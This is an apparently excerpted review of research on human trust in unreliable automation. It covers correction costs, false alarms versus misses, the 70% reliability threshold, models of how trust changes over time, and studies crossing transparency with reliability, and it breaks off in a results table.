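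Adding a history display might also change nothing, because operators may not read it. They have to divide their attention between the log and everything else on the screen, and they are least likely to look at the log when they are busy. If they open it only after something has gone badly wrong, they will learn about the failures that led up to the trouble but overlook the small ones they corrected without thinking. An experimenter would need to record where operators look, or ask what they remember, to know whether they took in the history.

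Research on the rifle-mounted aid suggests that where reliability information appears affects how well people use it. In a follow-up that Du and colleagues describe, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson displayed the reliability of the aid's readings either as part of the reading or separately. Participants depended on the aid more appropriately when the two were shown together. If people make less use of one figure because it is separate from the reading, they may make very little use of a list of forty past doses in another window.

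The choice of statistics in the history also matters. In a study by Du and colleagues, 60 people controlled simulated drones while an imperfect detector helped them look for threats in the drones' photographs. People depended on the detector more appropriately, and scored higher, when they knew how often it was right overall or how often each kind of output was right. They did worse when they knew what share of threats it caught and what share of harmless scenes it correctly passed over.

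Those last two figures are hard to use because they leave out how common threats are. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that catches 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat, then 10,000 bags will set off 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of alarms are genuine. An officer who read in the scanner's history that it had caught 95% of threats could easily trust its alarms far too much, even though that history was accurate.

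## How cheap correction makes failures acceptable

An operator can know exactly how often a machine fails and still be content to use it if correcting its failures takes less effort than doing without it. Kaltenbach and Dolgov gave this as their other reason why trust in the coffee machine held up at low reliability.

### Repeating a failed command

The simplest correction is to try again. Suppose a machine carries out each command with probability r, and the operator can see at once whether it has done so and repeats the command until it works. If failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely, then:

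Average attempts per command = 1 / r

An operator who repeats each command until it works needs an average of 1.05 attempts with a 95% reliable machine and 1.54 with a 65% reliable one, a difference of about half a press per command. Even at 65%, only about 12% of commands need more than two attempts, and about 4% need more than three.

The difference between the machines looks larger if the operator counts failures than if she counts time. Over 100 commands, she will make about 54 repeats with the worse machine and 5 with the better one, about ten times as many. But if each attempt takes three seconds, including the wait to see whether it worked, the 100 commands take 7.7 minutes with the worse machine and 5.3 with the better one. An operator who keeps a tally of failures has good reason to rate the two machines very differently, while one who only wants the job done may hardly care which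 she is using.

The calculation changes if failures persist, since a stuck valve won't respond to a second command either. If five in every 100 commands run into a fault that takes two minutes to reset, the resets alone add ten minutes, more than all the ordinary attempts combined. Even a quick retry is acceptable only if the process can wait. A three-second delay matters little when making coffee, but it could matter a great deal to a driver whose brakes haven't responded.

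### Comparing the machine with manual work

Most failures take more than a second press to repair, and operators miss some of them altogether. A more general comparison has to include both:

Average cost of using the machine = V + (1 − r) × [dR + (1 − d)H]

Here V is the cost of checking each output, d is the share of failures the operator catches in time, R is the cost of repairing a failure she catches, and H is the harm done by one she misses. The machine is worth using if the total is lower than M, the cost of doing the job by hand, including the cost of her own mistakes. In the retry case, V is zero and d is 1, so the total is just the cost of repairs.

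The figures below are invented. The night operator at the waterworks runs two machines. One turns her spoken notes into shift log entries, and the other doses coagulant.

| | Note-taker | Doser |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (r) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of failures caught (d) | 90% | 90% |
| Checking (V) | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Repairing a caught failure (R) | 60 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Harm from a missed failure (H) | 5 minutes | 10 hours |
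| Doing the job by hand (M) | 60 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Average cost of using the machine | 22 seconds | 14.8 minutes |
| Reliability at which it breaks even | 35% | 87% |

The operator should keep using the note-taker but work out the doses herself, even though the note-taker and the dosing machine are equally reliable. A garbled note wastes five minutes, while a bad dose that nobody catches clogs the filters and wastes ten hours.

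Harm from missed failures makes up 12 of the doser's 14.8 minutes per dose. If she never hears about the clogged filters, or if the day shift does all the cleaning, the doser will seem to take only 2.8 minutes per dose, and she will happily keep using it. Its failures may seem minor to her only because other people bear the serious ones.

The display also affects how much time is lost. If a better one helped her catch 99% of the doser's failures instead of 90%, the average time lost would fall to about 4.2 minutes, and the same 80% reliable doser would be well worth having. Showing an operator more of a machine's failures could therefore lower her opinion of it even though she would have a better reason to use it.

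### Whether people weigh these costs

People seem to check a machine's work more when checking is easy or mistakes have serious consequences. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measured how often people accepted a simulated AI's wrong answers. Participants recruited online had to find the way out of mazes. The AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time.

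In their first experiment, 340 people saw the AI's suggested exit from a maze, and some also saw its route highlighted. A wrong route always ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. Without the route, people accepted more wrong answers in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 ones. Highlighting the route made no detectable difference at either size, but in 50-by-50 mazes it reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. This fits the idea that people were saving effort. A small maze is easy to solve without the route, but in a large one, following a line is far less work than searching 2,500 squares.

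Writing the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") had no detectable benefit. The list contained the information needed to find the error, but readers had to map each word onto the maze. A small exploratory test made errors much easier to spot by turning the highlighted route blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied what a mistake cost by paying 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer in the largest mazes. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Someone who always followed an AI that was 80% reliable would lose an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower bonus and 10 cents at the higher. At the usual pay in these experiments, $4 for 20 minutes, people earn those sums in about half a second and 30 seconds. Hardly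 anyone can check a maze of that size in half a second, so accepting the AI's answer was sensible when the bonus was 1 cent.

These experiments measured dependence and were designed to keep trust from affecting it. The participants got no information about the AI's accuracy and, after the training rounds, no feedback on their answers. The results show that people respond to how much effort it takes to catch an error, but they don't show that trust stays intact when errors are easy to catch.

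The evidence on checking is mixed. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid, while the experimenters varied the cost of an error and the cost of checking. As the cost of an error rose, participants were less likely to accept the aid's answer without counting for themselves. But they were more likely to do so when the cost of checking was low, the reverse of what happened in the mazes. They also tended to rely on the aid too little overall, and the older group responded less to the changing costs. People evidently take costs into account, but they don't do the calculation shown in the table.

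### Being able to change the answer

An operator may also accept a faulty machine because she has some say over what it does, whether or not this saves her anything. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

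In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, only 32% chose to use a forecasting model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The figure rose to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, and to 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. People who could change the forecasts also made better ones, mainly because more of them used the model.

So far this looks like the effect of cheap correction. But in a second experiment, with 816 people, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the size of the permitted adjustment, and it hardly mattered:

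| Permitted adjustment | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Adjusting the model's forecasts by two percentiles can reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even if every adjustment is in the right direction. Yet people were nearly as willing to use the model with this limit as when they could adjust it by ten percentiles, and they did not use the full two percentiles they were allowed. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but are not especially concerned with having more.

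People made those choices before they had seen the model perform. In a third experiment, with 818 people, everyone used the model for ten forecasts and learned the average error before choosing a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to keep using the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust it in the first round, 30% now chose to take its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Part of that gap may exist because the people who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no mistakes to learn from.

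Repeating commands presumably left the coffee machine's operators in control of the result. If they forgave failures because they had that control, they might have been just as forgiving when a correction took ten seconds. An experiment that only made corrections slower would then find little change in trust, and researchers could wrongly conclude that being able to correct failures doesn't affect trust.

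### Misses, false alarms and easy tasks

Two machines with the same reliability can make different kinds of error. A false alarm reports something that is not there, and a miss fails to report something that is. For an operator who has to deal with the consequences:

Total cost of errors = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, compared false alarms with misses in a mock email program. An assistant highlighted sentences that seemed to ask for a meeting, and clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. Participants handled 20 emails, and the assistant was correct on 10 of them. One version made eight false alarms and two misses, and the other made two false alarms and eight misses.

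The 325 participants whose data Kocielnik and colleagues analysed gave the version with more false alarms a higher acceptance score, 5.65 out of 7 against 5.12, although the researchers had expected false alarms to put people off. They suggest that false alarms were easier to recover from. A user can dismiss a stray highlight at a glance, but after a miss she has to spot the request herself and enter the date and time by hand. If a false alarm took 2 seconds to deal with and a miss took 40, users would spend 96 seconds on errors over the 20 emails in the version with more false alarms, and 324 seconds in the other.

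They did not measure the effort of correcting errors, and the design leaves room for other explanations. Each version highlighted five emails correctly, so the counts imply that 7 of the 20 emails asked for a meeting in the version with more false alarms and 13 did in the other. The second group therefore had more meetings to arrange whatever the assistant did. Participants also rated the version with more false alarms as about 13 percentage points more accurate, although both were right half the time. But the rating scale ran from never to always correctly detecting meetings, and that version detected 5 of 7 requests while the other detected 5 of 13. Participants may have been rating the share of requests detected rather than overall accuracy.

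False alarms do more damage when someone has to stop work to deal with them. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave students in a flight simulation one of two aids, both 60% reliable. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the results as differences from flying with no aid. One aid caught every problem but gave a false alarm on 80% of the other occasions. It worsened performance by more than two standard deviations, a very large effect, on both measures listed. The other aid caught only 20% of problems but never gave a false alarm, and it had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

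A false highlight appears in an email the user is already reading, but a false alarm in a cockpit pulls a busy pilot away from something else. If a false alarm took 20 seconds to deal with and a miss took 5, the order of the two email assistants would reverse, and users would lose 170 seconds to the one with more false alarms and 80 to the other. Misses are also easier to overlook, which may be partly why people put up with them. Kocielnik and colleagues give the example of a film recommender, whose users never learn about the good films it failed to suggest.

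One kind of failure apparently damages trust even though it is easy to correct. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that operators lose trust in automation when it fails at tasks they can easily do themselves. Operators can usually correct such failures by just doing the task, but the errors are obvious and make the machine look incompetent. Someone who sees an aid miss something easy may well wonder how it handles the hard cases. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* also notes that how obvious the errors are may affect how far people depend on imperfect automation.

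This complicates the explanation that operators in the coffee experiment accepted failures because they were easy to correct. Obeying a plain command is among the easiest tasks for a machine, so each failure should have looked bad even though correcting it took only a press. Operators may judge a machine that ignores them differently from an adviser that gives a stupid answer, but easy correction alone does not guarantee that they will judge a failure leniently.

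### Why 70% is not a general threshold

Researchers often cite a reliability of about 70% as the point below which an automated aid stops being useful. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, whose method Rein and colleagues describe. Wickens and Dixon took from 16 studies 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if it did neither, and gave a few extreme cases 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores, and it crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

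Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with a stricter selection of 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They replaced the scores with the size of each effect in standard deviations, so that a result just short of statistical significance would no longer count as nothing. Their line was:

Effect of the aid = 7.11r − 4.64

The estimated effect of the aid crosses zero at 65% reliability, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects. The evidence that unreliable aids do harm came from only two studies, which the same research group ran with very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies contain no negative effects, so those studies alone could not show a crossing point.

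The threshold also depends on what counts as a correct response. Rein and colleagues wanted to use the threshold to judge a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. The program's reliability was above the confidence interval when they gave it credit for all the pairs of aircraft it had rightly ignored, and below the interval when they gave it no credit for those pairs.

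Even perfect data would not produce one threshold for every job. In the cost comparison, the machine breaks even when:

r = 1 − (M − V) / [dR + (1 − d)H]

The reliability threshold is higher when checking and repair take more work or missed failures do more harm, and lower when the job is harder to do by hand. At the waterworks, it was 35% for the note-taker and 87% for the doser. The average across many tasks may well be near 70%, but it is a poor guide to the threshold for a particular machine. The coffee machine's reliability of 65% was close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold, but theirs comes from studies of how well people perform with aids, most of which gave information or advice. Half a press per command is little effort compared with making the coffee by hand.

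Operators may also want to save attention, while experimenters measure performance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would perform better by ignoring it. Judged by performance, this is misuse. But the aid may be worth its errors to someone doing two tasks at once, because it frees some attention for the other task. She then has a reason to tolerate the errors, although she may have misjudged the harm they do.

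### Using a machine without trusting it

An operator can tolerate a machine, in the sense of continuing to use it, without trusting it. For example, she can know that it ignores a third of her commands and decide that it is still worth having, yet disagree with a questionnaire statement that it performs reliably.

Easy correction therefore explains continued use well, but high trust less well. The experiments on the effort of correction mostly support this through what they measured: Vasconcelos and colleagues counted accepted errors, Dietvorst and colleagues recorded people's choice of forecasting method, and Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether people would use the assistant or recommend it. For easy correction to keep trust ratings high as well, operators would have to base those ratings on how much trouble the machine gives them, as some probably do.

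Correcting errors can even reduce trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave a system feedback on its errors came to trust it less and to think it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. The task had objectively correct answers, and the effect did not appear in related work where the feedback was a matter of opinion. One plausible reason for the loss of trust is that people have to look closely at an error to correct it, which makes them more likely to remember it.

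Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust a model's forecasts had more confidence in it relative to themselves, which is nearly the opposite result. But their participants changed the forecasts without yet knowing how accurate they were. Someone who changes a forecast from 62 to 65 in this way is contributing to it, not recording a failure as they would by marking an answer wrong.

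Repeating an ignored command falls between the two. The operator knows the machine has failed, but she does not have to say so or work out what went wrong, so pressing again may leave less of an impression on her than marking an error would.

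## How trust changes over a run of successes and failures

Operators can come to trust two equally reliable machines differently, depending on when the failures occur. Suppose the night operator's doser gets its first four doses wrong and the next sixteen right, while a colleague's doser at another plant gets sixteen right and then four wrong. Both dosers are 80% reliable over the five hours, but the night operator's last four hours were all good doses, while her colleague has just watched an hour of bad ones.

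### Faults in a simulated milk plant

Some of the earliest experiments on how trust changes used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee describes the task and recreates a version of it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator controls the heating by hand and can either set the pump herself or leave it on automatic.

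Lee and Moray published an experiment with a plant of this kind in 1992. According to Jieun Lee, operators' trust was lowest when a fault first appeared. It then climbed even though the fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level. Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series equation, which predicts each rating partly from the one before. In simplified notation:

Trust(t) = a × Trust(t − 1) + b₁ × Performance(t) + b₂ × Performance(t − 1) + c₁ × Fault(t) + c₂ × Fault(t − 1) + noise

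Here t is the current trial and t − 1 the previous one. Trust in the current trial depends on trust in the previous trial, how well the plant performed in both, and any fault in either. The noise term represents everything else that affects trust.

The first term carries part of each change in trust over to later trials. Suppose a is 0.6, c₂ is zero, and a single fault lowers trust by 20 points without affecting the plant's performance. Trust is still down 12 points on the next trial, then about 7, then about 4. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on operators of a similar plant, likewise reports that the effects of brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

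With the same numbers, a fault that never went away would eventually lower trust by 50 points, because each trial would add a new loss to what remained of the old ones. Lee and Moray's operators lost less trust than that. The equation can account for their recovery because it has separate terms for performance. An operator who learns to work around a fault brings the plant's output back up, and her trust can rise with it. The coffee machine's operators may have adapted similarly but faster, since repeating a command is an obvious remedy.

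### Constant and variable errors

A fault is easier to work around when it is always the same. If a pump always delivers 10% more milk than the operator requests, she can ask for about 45.5 litres and get 50. If a second pump delivers a different wrong amount each time, no single adjustment will help. A simple count of correct responses would give both pumps a reliability of about zero, but she can predict how much the first one will deliver.

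In 1996 Muir and Moray tested whether constant and varying errors affect trust differently. They made a pump and the display of its flow rate each accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount. According to Jieun Lee, they found that trust tended to grow with experience when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not when its error varied.

Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators forgive failures with minor consequences. The coffee machine also showed incompetence when it ignored commands, but with the sparse display this apparently did not reduce trust.

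The finding on constant and variable errors did not replicate well when Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students at a Japanese university. The analysis covered nine of them, because the other three let the milk vat go outside its limits and crashed the plant. The type of pump error had no significant overall effect on trust. Trust rose over four runs when the pump was accurate (from 77.5 to 81.7 out of 100) and when its error varied (from 76.9 to 80.4), but did not rise significantly when the error was constant. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the published version of this replication as failed.

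There are also reasons to be cautious about the reversed pattern. The interaction between pump error and experience was statistically significant, but its Bayes factor was 0.01, meaning the data were about 100 times as likely without an interaction as with one. Also, the constant error was 10% while the varying error was typically under 2%, so the pump with the varying error was nearly always closer to its target.

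Students scored lower with the constant error, 90.8% against 95.1%, so they evidently did not compensate for it fully. A constant error is easy to compensate for only once the operator has worked out what it is. The students left the pump on automatic about 71% of the time overall and did not set the flow rate themselves during that time, which must have made a steady discrepancy harder to discover.

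The display had a clearer effect on trust, which averaged 83.0 when the display showed the true flow rate and 74.9 when its error varied. Some apparent distrust of a machine may therefore be a reaction to an erratic display.

### Larger losses than gains

Operators usually lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists this negativity bias as one of three properties of changing trust. The second is continuity, the inertia in Lee and Moray's equation. The third is stabilisation, meaning that an average person's trust settles over repeated use of the same machine.

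*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked trust at each intersection of a simulated automated drive. Trust grew slowly while the car performed well and dropped sharply once people saw that it was imperfect. In one drive, trust recovered gradually between the seventh and ninth intersections. Initial trust also varied widely, and people who reported good experience with advanced vehicle automation started at an average of 88.6.

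A small model shows what negativity bias does to an operator's trust. It resembles the delta rule for learning a machine's reliability, but has separate rates for successes and failures:

After a success: new trust = trust + α × (100 − trust)

After a failure: new trust = trust − β × trust

Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.2, both invented values, and the night operator and her colleague each start with a trust of 70 in their dosers. The night operator's trust falls to 29 after the four early failures, then recovers to 69 over the sixteen good doses. Her colleague's trust climbs to 87 and then falls to 36. At the end of the shift, the night operator's trust is nearly twice her colleague's, but averaged over all twenty doses, hers is 50 and her colleague's is 74.

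A questionnaire at the end of the shift would therefore give the opposite ranking of the two machines from ratings taken throughout. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, concluded that the average area under the curve of ratings over time measures trust across a person's whole experience better than a rating taken after the experiment. They also found that this overall trust eventually stabilises with repeated use. The latest rating may still be more useful to someone deciding whether to use the machine tomorrow.

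The same model gives the average level at which trust eventually settles for a machine of reliability r:

Settled trust = 100 × rα / [rα + (1 − r)β]

If successes and failures had equal weight, trust would settle at 95 for a 95% reliable machine and 65 for a 65% reliable one. With the rates above, it settles at 83 and 32. The gap grows from 30 points to 51 because the less reliable machine averages fewer than two successes between failures, too few for trust to recover, while the more reliable one averages 19.

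Negativity bias makes the coffee experiment's main result more surprising. If each ignored command had reduced trust in the machine much more than each obeyed command increased it, trust in the two machines should have differed greatly, even with the sparse display.

These patterns describe averages, and some people do not follow them. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) predicts with 70% accuracy which type of path a person's trust will take. One purpose is to identify people whose trust may not follow a Bayesian pattern, in which people update their trust after each outcome according to the laws of probability. A flat average could hide some operators who are losing trust in the machine and others who are slowly gaining it.

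### Starting with a poor machine

In the small model, early failures stop mattering after enough successes. Research on machines that improve suggests real operators may be less forgiving. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. Participants completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50 and rated their trust every ten trials.

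| Group | Reliability in each block | Average reliability | Trust over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 50% | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 75% | Fell steadily |
| Falling from 100% | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50% | 75% | Began high, then fell after a delay |
| Rising from 70% | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100, 100% | 90% | Rose for four blocks, then levelled off |

The first two groups, 98 people in total, experienced the same reliability levels in opposite orders. Their trust changed in significantly different ways over the session, although their average trust did not differ significantly. In the group that began at 50% reliability, trust kept falling as the aid became more reliable. That group's accuracy improved along with the aid's, which suggests that they were using its advice even as they reported trusting it less.

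Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that an aid that starts out no better than chance may damage trust in a way that later success cannot repair. In a second experiment, with 49 people, the aid began at 70% reliability, and this time trust rose. They advise waiting until automation is reasonably reliable, roughly 70%, before letting people use it.

The second experiment makes the advice plausible but does not show why it would work. The new group's aid started out more reliable, but it was also more reliable on average and spent half the session at 100%. In the first block, this group trusted its aid less than did the people whose aid began at 50%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a terrible start destroyed trust at once.

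Participants may also have had trouble noticing that the aid was improving. They saw each image for 1.2 seconds, the two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49, and nobody told them afterwards whether they or the aid had been right. On a task this hard, they may have blamed even a perfect aid for their own mistakes. Reliability affected trust more among participants with more confidence in their own judgement, possibly because they felt better able to assess the aid. The group that began at 70% grew more confident over the session, which may have helped them notice the improvement.

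Changes in reliability seem to be hard to notice in other tasks too. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that, in virtual reality, people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the probabilities of the outcomes would predict.

An operator who stops using a machine can also miss evidence that it has improved. If the night operator switches the doser off after a bad week, she will not see it perform well the following week. This cannot explain Rittenberg and colleagues' results, because their participants saw the aid's advice on every trial. But it could make trust recover much more slowly where operators choose when to use the machine.

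### Transparency and the loss after a failure

Transparency could change an operator's starting trust, how far trust drops after a failure, or how quickly it returns. Yang and colleagues studied momentary changes in trust and found signs that greater transparency weakens the "cry wolf" effect, in which operators begin to reject a system after repeated false alarms. The result was nearly the opposite in the coffee experiment, where the fuller display lowered trust in the machine that failed more often.

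Explaining failures in advance may have a similar protective effect. Jieun Lee cites 2019 driving-simulator research by Kraus and colleagues as evidence that trust can recover fully after a fault. In the second of two experiments, 47 people rode in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. For about half, the car malfunctioned midway and stopped safely at the roadside.

Kraus and colleagues varied transparency through what they told people before the drive. Some learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Others learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they also went through a malfunction during practice. The people whose car later malfunctioned gave these average ratings out of 7:

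| Preparation | Before the malfunction | Just after | One measurement later | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Full explanation and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust dropped by about half a point among people with little information and hardly at all among those who knew what to expect. By the end of the drive, the two groups trusted the car almost equally. Learning about the car's weakness did not significantly lower trust before the drive.

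The two rows represent groups of only 11 and 12 people. The dip and recovery were statistically significant in the first group but not the second, and Kraus and colleagues did not report a direct test of the difference between the groups. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice, because the same people had both. Someone who has already sat through one harmless emergency stop has good reason to stay calm during the next, regardless of what she was told about glare.

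The preparation was also very different from the coffee machine's longer display. Kraus and colleagues told drivers in advance why a rare failure might happen and let them see that it would end safely, which can make a single failure less alarming. A log of ignored commands shows an operator how often a machine fails without giving her a reason to excuse it, so it can make a pattern of failures more obvious.

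### Estimating trust from each decision

Measuring trust with a questionnaire after every trial interrupts the operator's work. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) instead built a model that estimates trust from what people do, and used it to study how transparency affects trust from one piece of advice to the next.

Their participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen. Before entering each one, a participant chose light or heavy armour, with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy. Anyone in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The display had three levels of transparency:

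- At the low level, it showed whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended.
- The medium level added a bar with the robot's reading of the danger.
- The high level also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could inspect for themselves.

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that researchers cannot see the states directly and have to infer them. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the latest inputs.

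The hidden states are trust and workload, each of which is either low or high. The inputs are the robot's current recommendation, whether its previous recommendation was right, and the level of transparency. The observations are whether the participant follows the advice and how long she takes to respond. To keep the model manageable, Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only the first of these and workload only the second. Trust then changes according to a set of probabilities:

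Probability of (next trust), given (current trust, recommendation, previous outcome, transparency)

Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to find the probabilities that made the observed decisions most likely. In the fitted model, participants have an 87% chance of starting with high trust. They follow the advice 97.9% of the time when their trust is high and reject it 99.7% of the time when their trust is low.

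Suppose that, just before a participant responds, the model estimates an 87% chance that she has high trust. The estimate rises to more than 99.9% if she follows the advice and drops to about 13% if she rejects it. Because one decision nearly determines the estimate, the model's "trust" is in practice very close to dependence. A participant who rejected a single recommendation because a thermal image showed a gunman would count as having low trust, even if she still thought well of the robot in general.

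The effect of transparency depended on both the current advice and the outcome of the previous one:

| Robot's current advice | Previous advice | Estimated effect of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | Wrong | High transparency is most likely to turn high trust into low; low transparency is least likely to restore it |
| Light armour | Right | The same, and low transparency is best at preserving high trust |
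| Heavy armour | Wrong | Medium transparency is best at restoring trust, and better than low transparency at preserving it |
| Heavy armour | Right | High transparency is most likely to turn high trust into low; low transparency is best at preserving trust and medium at restoring it |

After the robot advised wearing heavy armour, the chance of moving to or staying in high trust was above 91%. Akash and colleagues call this overtrust because the robot was wrong 30% of the time, although they note that it also reflects caution. But complying was the right choice even for someone who knew exactly how unreliable the robot was. When it recommended heavy armour, there was a 70% chance of gunmen. Following the advice took seven seconds, while ignoring it would have taken 17 on average.

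When the robot advised light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took an average of nine seconds, two more than putting on heavy armour regardless. Someone with the sparse display would have saved time by rejecting all such advice, but participants did not know the robot's failure rate. Those who saw the thermal images could try to reject only the wrong advice. The loss of "trust" at high transparency probably reflected better judgement in many cases, and participants with that display made the best decisions, though they also took the longest to respond.

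Akash and colleagues then let the display adjust its transparency according to the model's estimates of trust and workload. In two further studies, which analyzed 197 people, results with these adaptive displays fell between those with constant low and constant high transparency for both decisions and speed. When the researchers gave more weight to correct decisions, the display showed the thermal images more often to people who seemed to trust the robot a lot.

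The model takes little account of a machine's history. It includes whether the last recommendation was right, but earlier recommendations matter only through whether they left trust high or low. Suppose one person has just seen a good recommendation after nine bad ones, and another has seen ten good ones. A log like the coffee machine's would show them very different records, but the model treats them the same if both are now in the same state.

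## Later experiments that varied transparency and reliability together

Several later experiments have crossed transparency with reliability, and most of those that report trust ratings found no interaction. Lehman tried to reproduce the coffee experiment's pattern with an aid for spotting tanks. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had people choose vehicles for missions. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) had people watch a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had people work with a swarm, a group of machines that act together.

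Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, recorded the brain activity of pairs of people as they worked in a team with an artificial agent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, gave people an AI adviser for predicting incomes. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023), reports two experiments on assistants in cars that drive themselves but sometimes need the driver to take over.

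The table sets these experiments beside the coffee experiment. A dash marks a detail that the published abstracts and summaries leave out.

| Experiment | Task and number of people | Reliability | What fuller displays added | Advance information on reliability | Feedback | Interaction on trust | Interaction on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaltenbach and Dolgov | Running a coffee plant | 65%, 95% | Past processes | – | Temperature and pressure | Yes, on positive statements | – |
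| Lehman | Spotting tanks; 61 | 60%, 90% | One or two analyses behind the advice | The exact figure | After every image | None | None |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Choosing vehicles; 193 | 65%, 90% | How the aid had counted hazards | A description in words | After every mission | None | Yes, on hit rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Predicting incomes; 54 | 60%, 75%, 90% | Main factors, then confidence | None reported | After every prediction | Not reported | Yes, on following advice |
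| Wright and colleagues | Watching a robot | 67%, 100% | The robot's underlying logic | – | Errors visible in the scene | None | No advice to follow |
| Eloy and colleagues | Placing crime-prevention resources; 38 | Two levels, no percentages | Reasons and certainty | That some dates were harder | Scores after each round | None | None |
| Hussein and colleagues | Working with a swarm; 32 | 70%, 90% | – | – | – | None | None |
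| *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance*, second experiment | Riding in an automated car; 53 | Low, high | More information, in three amounts | – | – | Yes, on "cognitive trust" | – |

### Lehman's search for the coffee pattern

Lehman's 61 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker inside a box while searching satellite images for tanks. They had 15 seconds for each image, and an aid recommended "Tank Present" or "Tank Absent". Students could answer themselves or delegate the decision, which Lehman calls task shedding. The images came in blocks of five, and a student who delegated one image also delegated the rest of that block.

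The session had 60 images. The aid was right 60% of the time for 30 students (24 wrong recommendations) and 90% of the time for the other 31 (six wrong). Every student worked with three displays. The sparsest showed only the recommendation. The next added one analysis and its result, such as traffic patterns that resembled hostile movements. The fullest added a second analysis, of metallic signatures.

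Lehman expected the fuller displays to lower trust in the 60% aid but not in the 90% aid. After each block, students rated six statements about the aid on a scale from 1 to 12. Trust averaged 9.49 for the 90% aid and 6.92 for the 60% aid.

| Effect on trust | F | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
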